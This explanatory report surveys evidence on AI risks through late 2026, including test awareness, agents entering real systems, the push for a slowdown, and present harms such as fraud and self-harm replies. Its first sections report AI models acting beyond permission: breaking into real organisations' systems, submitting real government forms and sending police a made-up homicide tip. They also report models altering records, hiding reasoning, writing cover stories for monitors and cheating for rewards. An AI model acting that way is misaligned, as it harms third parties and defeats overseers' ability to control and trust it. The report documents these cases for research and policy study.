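Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Before the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers looked for signs of this in the model's internal activity. TechRadar reports that they found signals linked to concealment and strategic manipulation that didn't always show up in the model's answers, and that some of its awareness of being tested didn't show up there either. These signals are open to interpretation, however, and researchers may not have found them all.

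Developers now report on whether a model's awareness of being tested distorts its test results, but their reassurances can be limited. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, says only that this awareness did not "blatantly" undermine the model's results.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. In all four, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. One unreleased model stopped when it realised its target was a real organisation. Anthropic found this encouraging but said it needed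 more testing.

These four cases are better evidence of ability and confusion than of an inclination to do harm, because the models were doing what the testers had asked and had been led to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That search covered Anthropic's own records, and AISI has separately reported an incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

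### Deceiving people and working around instructions

GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker in 2023 was one example OpenAI had picked out. By late 2026, developers had many more examples, some from tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes actions Claude took on real websites without permission. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that was restricted or required payment, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

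*Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* (Mint) describes several of the cases. In one, Claude sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Its instructions banned creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but didn't mention forms. In another test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version didn't open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form.

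Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The police tip ended up marked as spam. Anthropic nevertheless suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Most of these models seem to have treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing their task. Nothing suggests that they wanted to harm anyone, but a false police report can do harm whatever the motive. The same behavior would be more dangerous in a more capable model with access to more important systems.

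Other tests look for deception that serves a model's own aims. In case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human colleague. They altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript. Researchers can use such cases to measure similar failures and build safeguards, but the cases don't show how often a model would do these things in normal work. Anthropic has made substantial progress on its older blackmail tests.

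That rate can't be calculated from published incidents either, because companies choose what to search for and what to disclose. An expert cited by Mint suspects the leading companies have had other incidents they missed or didn't disclose. Some of these companies now monitor their models more closely. OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning, and that the model must pass alignment tests before anyone at the company can use it.

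### From future systems to current ones

The 2023 open letter asked for a pause because of what GPT-4's successors might do. On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, argued for a slowdown because of what existing models had done. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. AI was contributing increasingly to the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast can't be checked before 2027, and AI company leaders have often predicted dates that were too early. It also depends on developers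 not having corrected the agents' behaviour by then.

He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. In his view, models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned almost nothing from studying them. Now researchers have plenty to study, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

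Amodei does not propose to stop training. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a global agreement that includes authoritarian countries.

The heads of rival companies quickly agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. These companies also have an interest in a coordinated slowdown because it could protect their lead over smaller competitors.

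Much of the disagreement was about whether a slowdown could work. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* reports that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down, but that he worried competitors would not coordinate. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would keep going. He now calls for talks with them, while admitting that verification will be hard.

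Others thought the companies were doing far too little. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, accused the companies of underinvesting in safety.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning had made the models better at cheating for rewards. Some also hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought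 researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

The sources are anonymous, Mills doesn't say what share of employees agree with them, and outsiders can't test the models. But the companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

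Some of the people Mills describes would keep the most powerful models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

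## How do present harms differ from the risks of advanced AI, and do they compete for attention?

Present harms are the damage that deployed AI already does, such as fraud, false information, discrimination and lost work. The risks of advanced AI concern what unreleased models might do, which worries some employees of AI companies. Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the people who suffer present harms. Experiments suggest that such talk doesn't make the public care less about these harms, but nobody has properly measured its effect on budgets and laws.

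### Fraud and fake voices

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related online crime, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The bureau's annual report on internet crime included a section on AI for the first time. AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total losses reported in Alaska Native News' *Cryptocurrency and AI Scams Bilk Americans of Billions*. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, though AI may not be the reason.

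iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* breaks the figure down. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, while calls that imitated the voice of a relative in distress cost victims just over $5 million. The FBI thinks the true totals could be higher. Only 7% of all investment-scam losses had a confirmed link to AI, and iTnews infers that most victims don't notice AI's role. Another explanation is that most scammers still manage without it.

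Much of the press coverage features deepfakes, which are fake recordings and images of real people. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Cybernews researchers found deepfakes in 179 of the 346 incidents the database listed for 2025, and in 107 of the 132 fraud cases, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. One woman in Florida lost $15,000 to someone using a copy of her daughter's voice. A British widow lost about £500,000 to people posing as the actor Jason Momoa.

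### Errors, discrimination and lost work

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey which found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. Wrong answers can therefore reach many people, but there is no good count of how many they hurt.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models tested on 6,000 questions in fields including health and law. The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. On an easier test, summarising news articles, the best 15 models made something up 1.8% to 5.4% of the time.

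Another test measures whether a model can distinguish what a user believes from what is true. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the questions correctly when the user's belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. This weakness is worrying in a model that advises patients who have misdiagnosed themselves or voters who have the wrong date for an election. But GPT-4o was well behind the best models by late 2026.

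The evidence on discrimination is patchier. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2026 American Civil Liberties Union article about more than a dozen wrongful arrests that resulted from police relying on facial recognition. AI also serves some groups worse than others. Several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when the questions were in a regional dialect. But Stanford HAI warns that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time. Nearly all leading developers publish their models' scores on shared tests of ability, but few publish scores on shared tests of bias.

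Lost work is hard to attribute to AI. Todd found no large effect on employment by October 2026, but particular groups, such as illustrators, could lose much of their income without changing national statistics.

### Users in crisis

Mengesha and colleagues estimate how often chatbots respond badly to American users who seek support about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models gave "undesired" replies in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to all chatbots:

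| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% |

The chatbots became safer per conversation, but so many more people used them that the total number of bad replies rose by about two-thirds.

An improvement late in 2025 is not visible in these yearly totals. The estimated share of undesired replies fell to about 20% in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 8% in October after an update. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave roughly 130,000 undesired replies in December 2025, about as many as in January 2024, although such conversations had become seven times as common.

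The estimate relies on OpenAI's judgement of ChatGPT's replies and assumes that other companies' chatbots behave the same way. That assumption is doubtful for the companion apps popular with teenagers, which tend to agree with users. An undesired reply also does not necessarily injure anyone. In one widely reported case, a 16-year-old died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly reinforced his distress. OpenAI denies that the chatbot contributed to his death.

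### What incident databases miss

According to Stanford HAI's slightly later count, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each submission to the database. The OECD's monitor instead collects news reports automatically in many languages, and it recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

Neither total measures how much harm AI does. The AI Incident Database held only 12 entries for 2025 that matched Mengesha and colleagues' question about self-harm, compared with their estimate of 4 million conversations. The entries also ranged in scale from individual deaths to an OpenAI statistic about its entire user base.

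A rising count of reported AI incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that public attention inflates the count, while incidents that become routine stop making the news and go uncounted. It suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger problem.

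News reports also favour sudden events and well-known companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as dependency, and that they include no accounts from children themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that people seldom report controls that worked, so successful prevention is rarely recorded.

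### How the two kinds of harm compare

| | Present harms | Risks of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Victims, complaints and lawsuits | Arguments, forecasts, laboratory tests and a few incidents |
| Scale | Many separate cases, from one person to millions | Potentially everyone at once |
| Reversibility | Society can learn from each case, though some victims never recover | The worst outcomes would be permanent for everyone |
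| Who is hurt | Particular groups, such as lonely teenagers or people whom software misidentifies | Potentially everyone, including later generations |
| Cause | Criminals, careless companies and unreliable systems | Misuse of much stronger systems, or systems that resist correction |
| Remedy | Law enforcement, liability, better products and compensation | Mostly prevention, because nobody could compensate the victims |

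There is much better evidence for present harms than for the risks of advanced AI, but the future harms could be much larger. People who weigh these two facts differently can accept everything in the table and still disagree about priorities.

Automated hacking is both a present harm and a risk of advanced AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, had listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026, including 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. It worked on its own in 25 attacks in total.

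These are counts of published reports, so they have the same biases as other incident data. The site considers AI's involvement confirmed in only about half of the cases. Failed attacks mostly go unreported, which is one reason Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether AI-assisted hacking is becoming more harmful per use. Even so, hacking was high on the 2023 list of extreme risks, and it now has ordinary victims. Securing a hospital's computers protects its current patients and makes it harder for a future swarm of agents to spread.

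### The charge of distraction

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the 2023 pause letter within days, in a statement published by Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023). The letter had cited their well-known paper on the dangers of language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that its "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

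They said the letter ignored three ongoing harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and false information, and a few people were gaining too much power. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future, for the focus on hypothetical risks. They also objected to describing AI as a powerful mind, because this encourages people to trust its output and hides the responsibility of the companies that build it. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

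That June, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

Another objection was about urgency. In May 2023 many AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres. This exposed a real tension in 2023, but the objection is weaker now that some company insiders want training to stop and Amodei has called for a slowdown.

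### The reply

Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Price compares the *Nature* editors to the NASA officials who dismissed engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100.

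This is a good argument against dismissing the risk, but a government can't use it to decide how to divide its budget. Taken too far, it would let anyone claim unlimited resources by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that leading experts in the field do not consider the chance of an AI catastrophe tiny. Other experts disagree, and nobody can measure that chance the way the FBI measures fraud.

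AGI-risk researchers also question whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms at all. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, including that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the extra hype takes attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the first step is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. Hype also doesn't necessarily make people ignore present harms, since companies worry about harms that damage their brands.

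Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. If so, people concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction are natural allies. That is often true on particular policies, but it doesn't address the complaint by Gebru and her co-authors about who sets the agenda. They wanted the people AI systems affect most, including migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

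### What Hoes and Gilardi found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 from the UK. One group read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent.

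Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be, though not every experiment included all three questions.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and about equally serious.

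One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, people who had read those headlines gave ratings 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop like the earlier one unlikely.

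The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but they provide little evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. A survey respondent can also worry about both kinds of risk without giving up either concern, whereas a legislator has limited time and a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next. Critics worry mostly about how legislators and foundations divide their time and money, and surveys of the public can't establish what drives those decisions.

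### Where money and political effort go

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the distraction theory but leave open how warnings about extinction affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to estimate what funders and lawmakers would have done without those warnings.

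Laws on reporting AI incidents offer some indirect evidence. Mengesha and colleagues explain that California's 2025 frontier AI law and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of leading developers. These companies must report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. They do not have to report a fraud that uses a cloned voice, or a chatbot that encourages one user to self-harm. The EU's AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms, and authorities don't have to publish the reports. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required companies to report AI incidents.

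Worries about catastrophe, then, shaped the reporting rules in the two American states, as critics would predict. But without those worries, legislators might have passed no law at all rather than a broader one. Other laws already forbid fraud and many kinds of discrimination.

Other political evidence is mixed. A Scientific American article complains that AI companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. In Britain, however, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The paper adds that neither side of the dispute pays enough attention to harms in poorer countries.

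Research on present harms and research on the risks of advanced AI may both lose more attention to the race for better models than to each other. Bengio and colleagues estimate that safety is a very small share of AI research, so either kind of work could grow a great deal without taking anything from the other.

AGI-risk researchers may also have a practical reason to talk more about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If they are right, people who want strict rules for advanced AI need support from voters who care about AI's present effects.

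### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, rejects the dispute's assumption that existential risks and present harms are separate. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a single event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, abruptly ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller disruptions gradually make society more fragile, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

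The mechanism comes from the study of complex systems such as power grids and financial markets. AI first causes local damage in several places. The damage spreads through the links between institutions, and different kinds make each other worse, so each shock leaves society less able to absorb the next. For example, lost jobs and false information both reduce trust in government, which makes it harder for the government to deal with either.

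Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fabrications. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and because people no longer believe official information, they riot instead of cooperating. Countries absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

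One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a severe shock would cause irreversible collapse, which is the weakest part of the argument.

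Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to monitor them and look for early warning signs. That is sensible, but until somebody identifies such signs, it will be hard to tell whether a series of disruptions is leading to a collapse.

The story also relies on more than present harms. It begins with an attack on several continents' power grids and includes AI-designed pathogens in its background, so it requires systems much more capable than GPT-4. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more modestly that AI's present effects could make *other* existential risks worse, a claim that is easier to defend. A society that can't agree on basic facts would presumably handle a pandemic, a nuclear crisis or a dangerous AI system less well.

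### Shared policies and real conflicts

Several policies would address both present harms and the risks of advanced AI. Public reporting of incidents would show regulators which harms are growing and could reveal early signs that people are losing control of AI systems. If AI companies had to pay for the damage their products cause, they would have a reason to test them more carefully, whether the danger was fraud or a cyberattack. The pause letter and its critics both supported ways to identify synthetic media. Keeping unreliable AI out of nuclear weapons systems would also help, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that the danger there is more likely to come from a flawed, fairly unintelligent system than from a highly intelligent one.

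Kasirzadeh suggests central oversight of the most advanced systems, alongside a network of specialised bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find.

Present harms and the risks of advanced AI first compete over which systems to regulate. A rule for the largest training runs doesn't cover a cheap voice-cloning tool or a police department's facial recognition, and a rule for products on sale doesn't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Legislators can pass both rules, but they often have time for only one.

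A pause would also divide the two camps, because it might prevent future dangers but would do nothing for people whom existing models already harm. A fund for fraud victims would help some of those people but would not prevent the future dangers.

Researchers who study present harms and those who study AGI risk disagree more deeply about openness. Gebru and her co-authors want companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, so that outsiders can find biases and hold the companies responsible. AGI-risk researchers often want some of this information kept secret, because it could help competitors or criminals build dangerous systems. A possible compromise is to give it only to independent auditors, though the people an AI system affects would then have to trust the auditors.

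Safeguards can also work against each other. To catch someone planning an attack, a company has to monitor its users' conversations, including those of people who confide in a chatbot about their health. Stanford HAI reports that training a model to do better on one measure, such as safety or privacy, often makes it worse on another, such as accuracy or fairness, and that there is no agreed way to decide between them.
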